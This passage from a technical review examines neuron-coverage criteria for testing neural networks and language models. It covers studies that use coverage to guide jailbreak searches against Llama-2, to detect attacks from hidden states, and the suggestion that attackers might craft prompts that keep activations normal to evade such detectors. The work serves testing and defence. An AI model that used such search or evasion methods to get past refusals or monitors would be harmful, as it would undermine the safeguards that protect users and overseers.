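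Ma and colleagues tested these criteria on networks for digits and photographs. In one digit network, 10,000 ordinary test images passed only 9.1 percent of the range boundaries. Adding 10,000 adversarial images raised this to 16.2 percent, and raised k-multisection coverage (with 10,000 sections per neuron) from 39.7 to 52.3 percent. The new measures therefore rose when attacks were added, whereas neuron coverage had not. However, the larger test suite had twice as many images, which may explain some of the increase. A better comparison would have added 10,000 new ordinary images instead.

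The three range criteria are also hard to apply to language models because their training data is enormous. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts, by their estimate 0.0002 percent of the training data, and they left the range criteria out of their study. A tester could estimate the ranges from a sample, but a small one would make them too narrow, and ordinary prompts would then count as boundary cases.

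### Distances and correlations

Neuron coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) proposed stricter criteria based on a rule engineers use for aircraft software. One of them, sign-sign coverage, applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. For each pair, the tester must find two inputs for which both neurons change sign while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This shows that the earlier neuron can affect the later one by itself.

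Sun, Huang and Kroening proved that this criterion is stronger than neuron coverage. It requires many more tests and far more computation. Ren and colleagues estimate that the work for each pair of tests grows with the square of the number of neurons. For GPT-3, which has 4.7 million MLP neurons, that is on the order of 22 trillion steps per pair.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, wanted a coverage measure that took less computation but was still hard to satisfy. They noted that 25 random images could bring neuron coverage of a digit classifier close to 100 percent. They treat the activations from one input as the coordinates of a single point, rather than scoring each neuron separately. They keep an input as new if its point is farther than a distance *L* from the points of all the inputs already kept, and coverage is the number of inputs kept. The tester has to choose *L* and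 which activations to record.

Odena and Goodfellow used this measure to guide fuzzing, an old technique for finding bugs in software. A fuzzer makes small random changes to an input, keeps the changed version if it reaches new coverage, and changes it further. Unusual inputs build up this way, whereas a purely random search keeps starting from ordinary ones. The fuzzer found a numerical error in all ten runs on a digit classifier that they had deliberately programmed badly, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

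One of their experiments resembles a search for jailbreaks. They trained a small model on Shakespeare to write text one letter at a time, and listed ten words that it should not produce. In 24 hours the fuzzer got it to write six of them, and random search got one. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run of each method on a tiny model that had not been trained to refuse anything.

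Distances ignore how neurons vary together. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, therefore based their criterion, NLC (short for "neural coverage"), on covariance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their activations tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activation spreads. For a layer with *m* neurons, NLC adds up the absolute covariances of all *m* × *m* pairs and divides by *m*²:

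NLC of a layer = (1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(neuron *i*, neuron *j*)|

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. NLC has no threshold to set and can start without training data, although a tester can use training data to initialize it. Its drawback is that it needs a lot of memory for large models, because it stores a table of every pair of neurons in each layer, while neuron coverage stores only one yes or no per neuron. For GPT-3's MLP neurons, those tables would contain about 230 billion numbers.

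### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the tester records one activation for each. The first prompt produces activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.3. A paraphrase produces 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A prompt on a different subject produces 0.1, 0.7, 0.0 and 0.6.

At a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt activates only neuron 1, so neuron coverage is 1/4. The paraphrase activates the same neuron and leaves coverage unchanged. The different prompt activates neurons 2 and 4, which brings coverage to 3/4. The tester can then look for a prompt that activates neuron 3, the only one not yet covered.

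If every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training, k-multisection coverage with k = 2 splits the four neurons' ranges into eight halves. The first prompt reaches one half for each neuron, or 4/8, and the paraphrase reaches the same four. The different prompt adds the lower half for neuron 1 and the upper halves for neurons 2 and 4, bringing the total to 7/8.

For TensorFuzz coverage, the paraphrase is a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.17, from the first prompt, and the different prompt is a distance of about 1.04 from the first prompt. With *L* set to 0.5, only the different prompt counts as new.

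| Criterion | What the tester needs beforehand | After the first prompt | After the paraphrase | After the different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | A threshold | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| k-multisection coverage, *k* = 2 | Each neuron's range, and *k* | 4/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| Boundary coverage | Each neuron's range | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | *k* (here 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
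| Top-1 neuron patterns | *k* (here 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TensorFuzz coverage, *L* = 0.5 | A distance, and which activations to record | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NLC | Nothing | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.038 |

The paraphrase raises all these scores except boundary coverage by little or nothing, and the different prompt raises them by a lot, as a tester would want. Boundary coverage stays at zero because no activation leaves the range from 0 to 1. If neuron 2 had never exceeded 0.6 in training, its activation of 0.7 would have raised the score to 1/8.

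But the agreement depends on the settings. With a threshold of 0, the first prompt covers three neurons and the paraphrase covers the fourth with an activation of only 0.1, so coverage reaches 100 percent after two prompts that mean the same thing. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage is still 1/4 after all three prompts. Cutting each range into four sections instead of two lowers the final k-multisection score from 7/8 to 7/16. A tester can use the scores to compare test suites under fixed settings, but a score by itself means little.

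### Criteria designed for language models

An image classifier processes a picture once, but a language model repeats its calculation for every token it writes. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposed nine criteria, in three groups, that take this repetition into account.

Four of them measure attention. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each produce a list of numbers. Xie and colleagues summarize each list by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much extreme values contribute to the spread). They then apply k-multisection coverage to each summary, with heads in place of neurons.

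Three criteria measure neuron activity. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold at least once while the model writes its answer. Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage counts only neurons that exceed the threshold more than a set number of times for the same prompt. Instant top-k neuron coverage counts neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one token.

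The last two measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. One uses entropy, which is close to zero when nearly all the probability falls on one token, as with "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and about 3.6 bits when a dozen colors are equally likely. The other uses the average likelihood of the output. In both cases the tester divides the possible values into sections and counts how many sections the tests have reached.

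The main experiment tested whether these criteria help find bad answers. The researchers started with prompts from three collections of factual questions and one collection of text openings that tend to draw out toxic language. They changed words and punctuation at random, and if a new prompt reached new coverage, they kept it to alter further. Other models judged whether each answer was untrue or toxic. The success rate was the share of test prompts that led to such an answer.

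| Model | Average success rate with the nine criteria | Average success rate with the three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 76 | 57 |
| Vicuna | 49 | 43 |

One comparison method used the same procedure but kept prompts at random. The other two were versions of AutoDAN, an automated method for attacking language models. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage did best in six of the eight combinations of model and collection. On one set of factual questions with LLaMA2-7B, it reached 86, compared with 60 for the random version and 70 for the better version of AutoDAN. The 26-point gap over the random version is fairly good evidence for coverage, because the two differed only in how they chose prompts to keep.

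The experiment is less informative about malicious attacks, because the researchers did not count jailbreaks, and answering a trivia question wrongly is a very different failure from helping with a weapon. Both models were also small and are now far behind the leading ones.

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that a criterion that is useful for guiding a search can be nearly useless for judging whether testing is complete. They generated 1,000 test prompts for LLaMA2-7B from questions in a single category, and instant hyperactive neuron coverage was already 91 percent. With questions from all categories, it was 99.6 percent. A tester who stopped at 90 percent would have missed most of the categories. Instant top-k neuron coverage rose more, from 19 to 32 percent, but nobody knows what percentage would be enough.

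### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Neuron coverage depends on how active the tester decides a neuron must be to count. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, varied this threshold while keeping the networks and the standard sets of test images the same. For the digit classifier LeNet-1, coverage was 100 percent at a threshold of 0, 31 percent at 0.5 and 24 percent at 0.75. For the larger network ResNet20, it fell from 99 percent at 0.5 to 14 percent at 0.75. Two testers who both report 80 percent neuron coverage may therefore mean different things. Statement coverage of a program avoids this problem, because a line of code either runs or does not.

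The threshold also weakens the main argument for coverage. A line of code that never runs has no effect on the output, so tests cannot expose a fault in it. But Yuan and colleagues point out that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output. In the example, neuron 4 passes its activation of 0.3 to the next layer after the first prompt, though neuron coverage counts it as untested. Usman and colleagues add that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that changes in behavior come from changes in the neurons' values. They conclude that activating a neuron once or a few times may not be enough to expose a vulnerability. k-multisection coverage partly answers this objection by requiring many different values from each neuron, but the number of sections is still arbitrary.

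Another difference is that a fault in a program usually has a location, such as line 7 of the ticket program, while a network's answer depends on many neurons at once. There may therefore be no single neuron that a tester could activate to find the fault. Pei and colleagues cited research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, though they admitted that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. Yuan and colleagues argued instead that the neurons in a layer work jointly and that the layer is the smallest sensible unit.

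This matters when testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. If one neuron is active both for a chemistry lesson and for a request to make poison, the lesson is enough to cover it. The coverage score doesn't show that the neuron's part in answering the harmful request remains untested.

Neuron coverage could miss faults even if each neuron responded to only one feature. In the clown example, an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron. Two photographs therefore cover both neurons, although no test has included a red nose. So neuron coverage can miss the fault that Pei and colleagues used to argue for it.

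Top-k patterns, TensorFuzz coverage and NLC fit the argument better because they can all change in response to unusual combinations. But there are so many possible combinations that none of the three has a total that testers could realistically reach. They can show that a new prompt differs from earlier ones, but not how much of the model's behavior remains untested.

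## The study that applied neuron coverage to jailbreaks

Researchers designed most coverage criteria for image classifiers, so it was unclear whether they would respond to jailbreaks. Zhou, Li and colleagues tried five of these criteria on four language models in *Investigating Coverage Criteria in Large Language Models*, first posted in August 2024. This paper is an early version of their study attributing jailbreaks to inadequate testing, which they presented under a new title at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2025. The study is the main evidence for using neuron-level coverage against jailbreaks.

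### Clusters in the hidden states

Coverage can help testers find jailbreaks only if attacks produce different internal values from other prompts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ran 800 prompts through Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta. They used 200 everyday questions and instructions, 200 paraphrases of these by GPT-4, 200 plainly harmful requests that the model should refuse, and 200 attacks in which an automated method had added text to harmful requests.

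The researchers recorded the hidden states at four of the model's 32 blocks and sorted them with k-means clustering, which puts each point in the group whose average is nearest, without using labels for the kinds of prompt. At the last block, the prompts formed three clear groups: ordinary prompts and their paraphrases, harmful requests, and attacks. The ordinary prompts and paraphrases stayed together at every block, while the harmful requests and attacks began in one group and separated as they passed through the network.

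So the hidden states contain information that distinguishes these attacks even from requests the model refuses. But all the attacks came from one method, so the experiment can't show that different kinds of jailbreak have anything in common. A coverage score may still miss the difference, because it discards most of this information.

### The test suites

Zhou and colleagues set three requirements for a useful criterion. Coverage should rise little when a tester adds paraphrases of earlier tests, but a lot when the tester adds attacks. It should also behave similarly in models of different sizes and designs.

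The base suite contains 1,500 ordinary prompts from a collection of everyday instructions. Three larger suites of 2,000 prompts each add 500 paraphrases, 500 plainly harmful requests or 500 attacks. Three more suites replace 500 of the ordinary prompts with these same kinds of prompt, keeping the total at 1,500. The harmful requests and attacks come from JailBreakV, a collection that pairs each harmful request with a version rewritten to get past a model's refusals.

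The four models, all with public weights, were OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They range from 125 million to 27 billion weights, and even the newest dates from 2024. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no refusal training, so strictly speaking nobody can jailbreak them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia-12B may answer harmful requests without any attack, and they don't report how many of the 500 attacks worked on each model. The experiment therefore measures how coverage responds to prompts written as attacks, whether or not they succeed.

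### Paraphrases against attacks

The researchers measured all five criteria at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured attention layers and MLP layers separately. The table shows how much each criterion grew in the attention layers, averaged over the four models, when the researchers added 500 prompts to the base suite.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 harmful requests | 500 attacks |
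|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.65% | 44.03% |

These percentages are relative to the base suite. In Llama-2, for example, the base suite covered 51 percent of the attention neurons. Adding paraphrases raised this to about 53 percent, and adding attacks instead raised it to about 61 percent.

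The number of top-k neuron patterns grew by almost the same amount for paraphrases as for attacks, which makes the criterion useless for this purpose. Zhou and colleagues set *k* to 1, so a pattern lists the single most active neuron in each layer, and two prompts share a pattern only if they agree in every layer. In Llama-2, the 1,500 base prompts produced 1,500 different patterns. Another 500 prompts could add at most 500 patterns, and the paraphrases and the attacks each added at least 495. The criterion was in effect counting prompts, so a tester could raise the score indefinitely by rewording old ones.

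The 500 harmful requests added only 370 patterns in Llama-2 and about as many in the other models. If nearly every different prompt has its own pattern, about 130 of the requests were probably duplicates, which could easily happen if several attacks in the collection were versions of the same request. Duplicates can't raise coverage, so the middle column probably understates how much 500 different harmful requests would add.

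TensorFuzz coverage distinguished attacks from paraphrases well on average, but poorly in two models. In Llama-2, it grew by 24.9 percent for paraphrases and 25.3 percent for attacks, and in Gemma-2 by 31.0 and 32.4 percent. Nearly all of the average difference came from the two models without refusal training.

Zhou and colleagues recommend neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage. They reject NLC as unstable, because attacks raised it by 109 percent in OPT-125M but only 5 percent in Llama-2. This choice is debatable, because NLC, though less consistent, separated attacks from paraphrases better in three of the four models. Attacks raised neuron coverage about four to six times as much as paraphrases did in every model. They raised NLC only 2.5 times as much as paraphrases did in Llama-2, but between 7 and 41 times as much in the other three.

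NLC also had no settings to adjust, whereas the researchers gave neuron coverage a different threshold for each model (0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50), chosen "for the best performance". A criterion tuned to each model will naturally look stable across models. They don't describe choosing the thresholds on one set of prompts and checking them on another, which would have been a fairer test. The evidence that neuron coverage meets the stability requirement is therefore weak, though the gap between paraphrases and attacks is large enough that tuning may not explain all of it.

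### Which layers and tokens to measure

To compare parts of the network, Zhou and colleagues combined the results for paraphrases and attacks into one number, which they call relative coverage growth:

relative coverage growth = max[(coverage with attacks − coverage with paraphrases) / coverage of the base suite, 0]

A high value means that attacks add much more coverage than the same number of paraphrases.

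| Model | Neuron coverage, attention | Neuron coverage, MLP | Top-k coverage, attention | Top-k coverage, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6.00% | 4.29% | 6.10% | 3.43% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.67% | 2.16% | 11.65% | 21.09% |
| Pythia-12B | 19.28% | 0.76% | 10.46% | 6.99% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 7.35% | 0.89% | 11.32% | 3.67% |

Attention layers did better than MLP layers in seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers suggest this is because attention combines information from the whole prompt. The result in Pythia-12B has a simpler explanation, which is that the base suite had already covered 93 percent of the MLP neurons, so coverage could grow by at most about 8 percent. But this can't explain the result in Gemma-2, where the base suite covered only 52 percent.

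The difference in neuron coverage between attacks and paraphrases was concentrated in blocks 1 to 8 of 12 in OPT-125M, 5 to 21 of 32 in Llama-2, and 5 to 30 of 46 in Gemma-2. In Pythia-12B it appeared much later, in blocks 23 to 33 of 36. Testers could save work by measuring only the useful blocks, but they would have to find them again for every new model.

The researchers also let each model write ten more tokens and measured coverage along the way. This did not make attacks easier to tell from paraphrases, and in the three larger models it made the difference in coverage smaller. They conclude that the end of the prompt is the best place to measure. Measuring there also takes the least compute, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. But an attack can raise the score even if the model then refuses, so testers still need to check the answers.

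### Detecting attacks while a model is in use

Zhou and colleagues tested three applications, starting with a jailbreak detector. For each prompt, it counts the active attention neurons in each block, which gives a short list of numbers (12 for OPT-125M). A small neural network then uses the list to classify the prompt as ordinary or an attack. The researchers trained the network on 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 attacks. They tested it on new prompts from the same two collections, a set of factual questions, and three sets of attacks made with other methods.

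| Test set | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | 97.0% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Factual questions | 95.5% | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| JailBreakV attacks | 91.4% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| GCG attacks | 88.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepInception attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Masterkey attacks | 99.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Average | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.7% |

The new detector averaged 93.61 percent over the three models. On Llama-2, the best alternative, which grouped prompts by k-means clustering, averaged 76.8 percent. Filters that flag improbable text correctly identified nearly all the ordinary prompts but missed most attacks written in fluent language. The new detector also performed fairly well on attack methods that were not in its training data.

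The detector's false alarms would be a problem in practice. If a service running Llama-2 received a million ordinary requests and 1,000 attacks, and the detector performed as it did on the everyday instructions and JailBreakV, it would catch about 970 attacks. It would also flag about 44,000 ordinary requests, so only about one flagged request in 46 would be an attack.

Even a perfect detector would only protect a model in use, much like the classifiers that OpenAI already runs on its models' internal values. A developer could not use it to judge whether the tests before release had been thorough. The detector measures neuron activity for one prompt at a time and doesn't compute the coverage of a test suite, so its accuracy is not evidence that high coverage means good testing.

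Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, developed the detector further, calling the approach hidden-state forensics. They first find the layers where ordinary and abnormal prompts differ most. A simple version of their detector counts the active neurons in those layers, and a fuller version uses the activations themselves. On jailbreaks, the simple version averaged 97.4 percent accuracy across four models with up to 70 billion weights. The fuller version reached about 99.5 percent, so reducing activations to counts loses some useful information.

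They then tested both versions on two collections of attacks not used in training. The fuller version detected 91 to 100 percent of these attacks, depending on the model and collection, and the simple version detected 71 to 100 percent. Detection increased the model's processing time by 1 to 12 percent, with the smallest increase in the largest model.

The layers recommended for measuring coverage are apparently not the best ones for detecting a single attack. In the newer study, counts from Llama-2's MLP layers alone gave 99.1 percent accuracy on the jailbreak sets, compared with 96.3 percent for attention layers alone. The researchers also admit that an attacker might look for prompts that keep the activations looking normal. They expect this to be difficult but did not test it, and a deployed detector would have to withstand such adaptive attacks.

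### Choosing and generating tests

The other two applications are closer to testing before release. One helps testers decide which prompts to run first. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much each paraphrase raised coverage when added to the base suite, and used the average increase as a cutoff. A prompt that adds less than this counts as redundant, and one that adds more gets priority.

The researchers tested the rule on 500 paraphrases and 500 attacks. Depending on the model, it marked 73 to 92 percent of the paraphrases as redundant and gave priority to 78 to 98 percent of the attacks. The average accuracy was 84.6 percent for OPT-125M, 90.6 percent for Llama-2 and 83.6 percent for Pythia-12B. The researchers describe only one set of 500 paraphrases, so they probably used the same ones to set the cutoff and to test it.

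A red team can usually tell an attack from a paraphrase of an everyday question, but it probably has thousands of attacks and wants to choose those that will expose different weaknesses. The experiment doesn't test whether coverage helps with this choice, because it doesn't compare the attacks with one another or check whether those that add more coverage succeed more often. The results support using coverage to remove repetition from a test suite, but provide little evidence about whether it can rank the remaining tests.

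The last application uses coverage to search for new jailbreaks, much as a fuzzer searches for bugs. The researchers started with five jailbreaks for Llama-2 and had GPT-4 write ten new versions of each. From each group of ten, they kept the version that raised coverage most and used it to start the next round. For comparison, they repeated the process but chose a version from each group at random. Each method produced 50 prompts per round and 250 over five rounds.

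| Round | Successful prompts, chosen by coverage | Successful prompts, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

It is unclear whether these figures are separate counts for each round or running totals. They are described as the successful prompts produced "in" each round, which suggests separate counts. If so, the coverage method succeeded with 92 of its 250 prompts and the random method with 31. But neither column ever falls, as one would expect of running totals, and if that is what they are, the final result is 32 against 12. Coverage found roughly three times as many jailbreaks on either reading, but its success rate is 37 percent if the figures are separate counts and 13 percent if they are running totals.

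In the first round, choosing prompts by coverage led random choice by 6 successes to 2, although both methods had only rewritten the starting prompts and coverage had not yet affected any choice. This shows how much chance can matter in an experiment this small. The later rounds are better evidence. If the figures are running totals, coverage added 26 successes after the first round and random choice added 10.

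This is the most relevant of the three applications, and its result fits with the finding by Xie and colleagues that coverage helps a search for untrue or toxic answers. But the result comes from one model and five starting prompts. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since an attacker would normally build on the prompts that came closest to working. The researchers counted successful prompts without checking how different they were, so all 32 could be variations on one jailbreak, which a developer might block with a single fix.

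### Computing cost and access to the model

Zhou and colleagues considered thirteen criteria and ruled out eight as impractical for language models. Three of these are the range criteria, which depend on the enormous training data. Another three are versions of "surprise coverage", which have the same problem because they measure how far a prompt's activations differ from those for the training data. The last two trace a network's decision paths or the causal links between its neurons, using methods that only work on small networks. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the remaining five as the only neuron-level criteria that testers can adapt to language models.

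Zhou and colleagues needed about 650 megabytes per prompt to store the hidden states. Neuron coverage doesn't require this storage because a tester can update a list of covered neurons after each prompt and discard the activations. A yes or no for each of GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons would fit in about 0.6 megabytes. The extra computation is also small, since the model has to process every test prompt anyway. Storage and computation requirements are a good reason to reject many of the criteria, but not much of an argument against neuron coverage itself.

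Access is a bigger obstacle, because outside testers of closed models rarely see the internal values that all five criteria require. They could measure coverage on a model with public weights instead, but the score might not hold for the closed one. Alternatively, the developer could run the testers' prompts and tell them which ones added coverage. The testers would have to trust the developer's measurements, but the weights would stay private.

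### Replacing ordinary prompts with attacks

The suites with 500 added attacks are larger than the base suite, so some of their extra coverage could come from size alone. Other suites stay the same size as the base suite because they replace ordinary prompts instead of adding to them. Replacing 500 ordinary prompts with attacks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 10.7 percent, while replacing them with paraphrases lowered it by 4.0 percent. The attacks therefore activated more new attention neurons than an equal number of everyday instructions did.

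The MLP layers show no such advantage. Replacing ordinary prompts with attacks raised neuron coverage there by 1.1 percent in Llama-2 and 0.5 percent in Gemma-2, and lowered it by 1.9 percent in OPT-125M and 1.6 percent in Pythia-12B.

The study has no suite that adds 500 new, unrelated ordinary prompts to the original 1,500, though the replacement suites partly make up for this. The ordinary prompts also all come from one collection of short everyday tasks, while the attacks come from another collection and are written very differently. Harmless prompts from a third source, such as legal contracts or long fiction, would have helped separate the effect of an attack from the effect of unfamiliar text.

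## Does neuron coverage detect attacks or only unfamiliar text?

Attacks raise neuron coverage, but any text that differs enough from the rest of the test suite might do the same. A rising score would then show only that the new prompts are unusual. Most attacks are also unusual text, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Researchers had doubts about coverage long before anyone applied it to language models, and Ren and colleagues have since compared the two explanations directly.

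### Earlier doubts

Doubts about coverage began with ordinary software, where Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that code coverage is a weak guide to how well a test suite finds bugs. Larger suites tend to run more lines of code and find more bugs, so coverage and the number of bugs found can rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. A fair comparison therefore needs suites of the same size.

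Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum with very few inputs. In an early version of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. They picked 25 images at random and altered them slightly to raise coverage. Coverage reached almost 100 percent in all ten networks, yet none of the 25 images was adversarial. But when the researchers used their stricter sign-sign criterion, 6 to 19 percent of the test pairs exposed an adversarial example.

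In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) covered every neuron of the digit classifier LeNet-1 with only two images, at a threshold of 0, and kept finding errors after that. By contrast, Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 standard test images through three digit networks and covered only 58 to 84 percent of the neurons. But at settings where two images can cover every neuron, full coverage is no evidence that testing is complete.

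Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage helps testers find errors. They took two standard algorithms that alter images to fool a network, and added a reward for spreading activity evenly over the neurons in a layer. They varied the size of the reward to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. They used eight networks, which read digits, recognized objects or steered cars.

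The researchers then calculated how closely coverage tracked the share of images that fooled the network, for each network and algorithm at four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive. Those 2 came from the same network and algorithm. With the other algorithm, that network had correlations close to zero at the same thresholds. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

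This is good evidence against raising coverage for its own sake, but weaker evidence about coverage in general. The algorithms had to pursue two goals, and a search with a second goal will usually do worse at the first. The attacks succeeded less often as the reward for coverage grew, from an average of 65 percent of the time with no reward to 35 percent with the largest one. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted fooled images, not different kinds of fault, so a suite with fewer successes could still have exposed more kinds. They "do not claim that NC is useless" and warn mainly against making it the goal when generating tests.

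### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues examined six transformers with 12 million to 7 billion weights: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. They trained the models for four classification tasks: sorting news by subject, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also included two writing tasks, translation and summarization.

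They tested seven criteria: neuron coverage at three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three section counts, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, the covariance-based NLC, its variant NLC+, and causality-aware coverage, which measures how many of the links between neurons in adjacent layers show up in the test data. This made eleven settings in total.

For the main experiment, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made 5,000 noise samples by changing letters or words without changing the model's answer, and 5,000 adversarial samples with similar changes that made the model answer incorrectly. In one pair of questions, for example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led the model to treat two different questions as equivalent.

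If coverage detects errors, the adversarial samples should raise it much more than the noise does. The table shows how many percentage points coverage rose when the researchers added each set to the original texts. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, have the same design as chatbots. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once, and T5 combines the two designs.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: adversarial | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: adversarial | Combined: noise | Combined: adversarial |
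|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

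Ren and colleagues report that the adversarial samples raised coverage by an average of only 0.32 percentage points more than the noise did. They give 0.28 in their results section, and the increases they print for all eleven settings work out to a difference of 0.23. The discrepancy hardly matters, because all three figures are small next to the total increase. By the printed increases, the noise raised coverage by 4.6 points on average and the adversarial samples by 4.8. About 95 percent of the increase from adversarial samples therefore came from adding altered text of any kind.

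The remaining difference is probably not all due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and the adversarial samples raised coverage significantly more in 16 of the 33 combinations of setting and model design. But the attack algorithms kept changing a text until the model got it wrong, so they may have altered the texts more than the noise did. In that case, unfamiliar text also explains part of the remaining difference.

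Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, were an exception to the average. In these models, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose more than twice as much for adversarial samples as for noise, so the study doesn't show that neuron coverage misses errors in them. This exception matters because neuron coverage is one of the two criteria that Zhou and colleagues recommend for jailbreaks, and all four of their models were decoder-only. But noise still raised coverage nearly half as much as adversarial samples did, so a tester who sees the score rise can't tell which of the two caused it.

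### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage did much better when Ren and colleagues used it to compare how varied test suites are. They built one suite from 5,000 different texts. They built a second by taking a small sample of those texts and adding slightly altered copies until it reached 5,000, and a third by adding even more altered copies to the same sample. A good measure of variety should rank the 5,000 different texts highest, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one.

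On the classification tasks, the criteria ranked the different texts first, the larger set of copies second and the smaller set of copies third in 26 of 33 cases. In Llama-2, strong activation coverage for the three sets was 45, 36 and 27 percent respectively. The different texts scored highest even though there were fewer of them than in the larger set of copies, so coverage reflects the variety of the tests as well as their number. On the writing tasks, the ranking was correct in 18 of 22 cases.

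Most of the failures on the classification tasks had simple causes. Three came from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where the score was already too close to 100 percent to show a difference. Another three came from NLC and NLC+.

The researchers also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. If it does, coverage should rise at each step from 2,500 texts in one category, to 5,000 in the same category, to 5,000 split evenly between two categories. It did in 30 of 33 cases. In Llama-2, doubling the texts within one category raised strong activation coverage from 29 to 33 percent. When the added texts came from a second category instead, coverage rose to 45 percent.

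These results support using coverage to measure variety, but weaken the case for using it to detect attacks. The second category in this experiment might be sports news added to a test suite of business news. If harmless text on a new subject raises coverage by 16 points, a similar increase after adding jailbreaks is not evidence that coverage has detected anything dangerous.

### Why adding tests can lower NLC

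A basic requirement for a coverage criterion is that adding tests never lowers the score. In code coverage, a line stays covered once any test has run it. NLC breaks this rule. In all 13 comparisons that Ren and colleagues report, adding adversarial samples lowered NLC, even though the suite then contained more tests that exposed errors. In Llama-2, for example, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177.

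This happens because NLC adds up variances and covariances, which are averages over all the tests. A new value near the mean lowers the average spread. Suppose *n* tests give one neuron activations with mean μ and variance σ², and a new test gives a value at distance *d* from μ.

The new value moves the mean toward itself by *d*/(*n* + 1). Before the change, the squared distances of the old values from the mean added up to *n*σ². Measured from the new mean, they add up to *n*σ² + *nd*²/(*n* + 1)². The new value lies *nd*/(*n* + 1) from the new mean, so it contributes *n*²*d*²/(*n* + 1)². Together this makes *n*σ² + *nd*²/(*n* + 1). Dividing by the new number of tests, *n* + 1, gives the new variance:

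new variance = *n*σ²/(*n* + 1) + *nd*²/(*n* + 1)²

This is smaller than σ² if *nd*²/(*n* + 1)² is smaller than σ²/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to:

*d* < σ × √((*n* + 1)/*n*)

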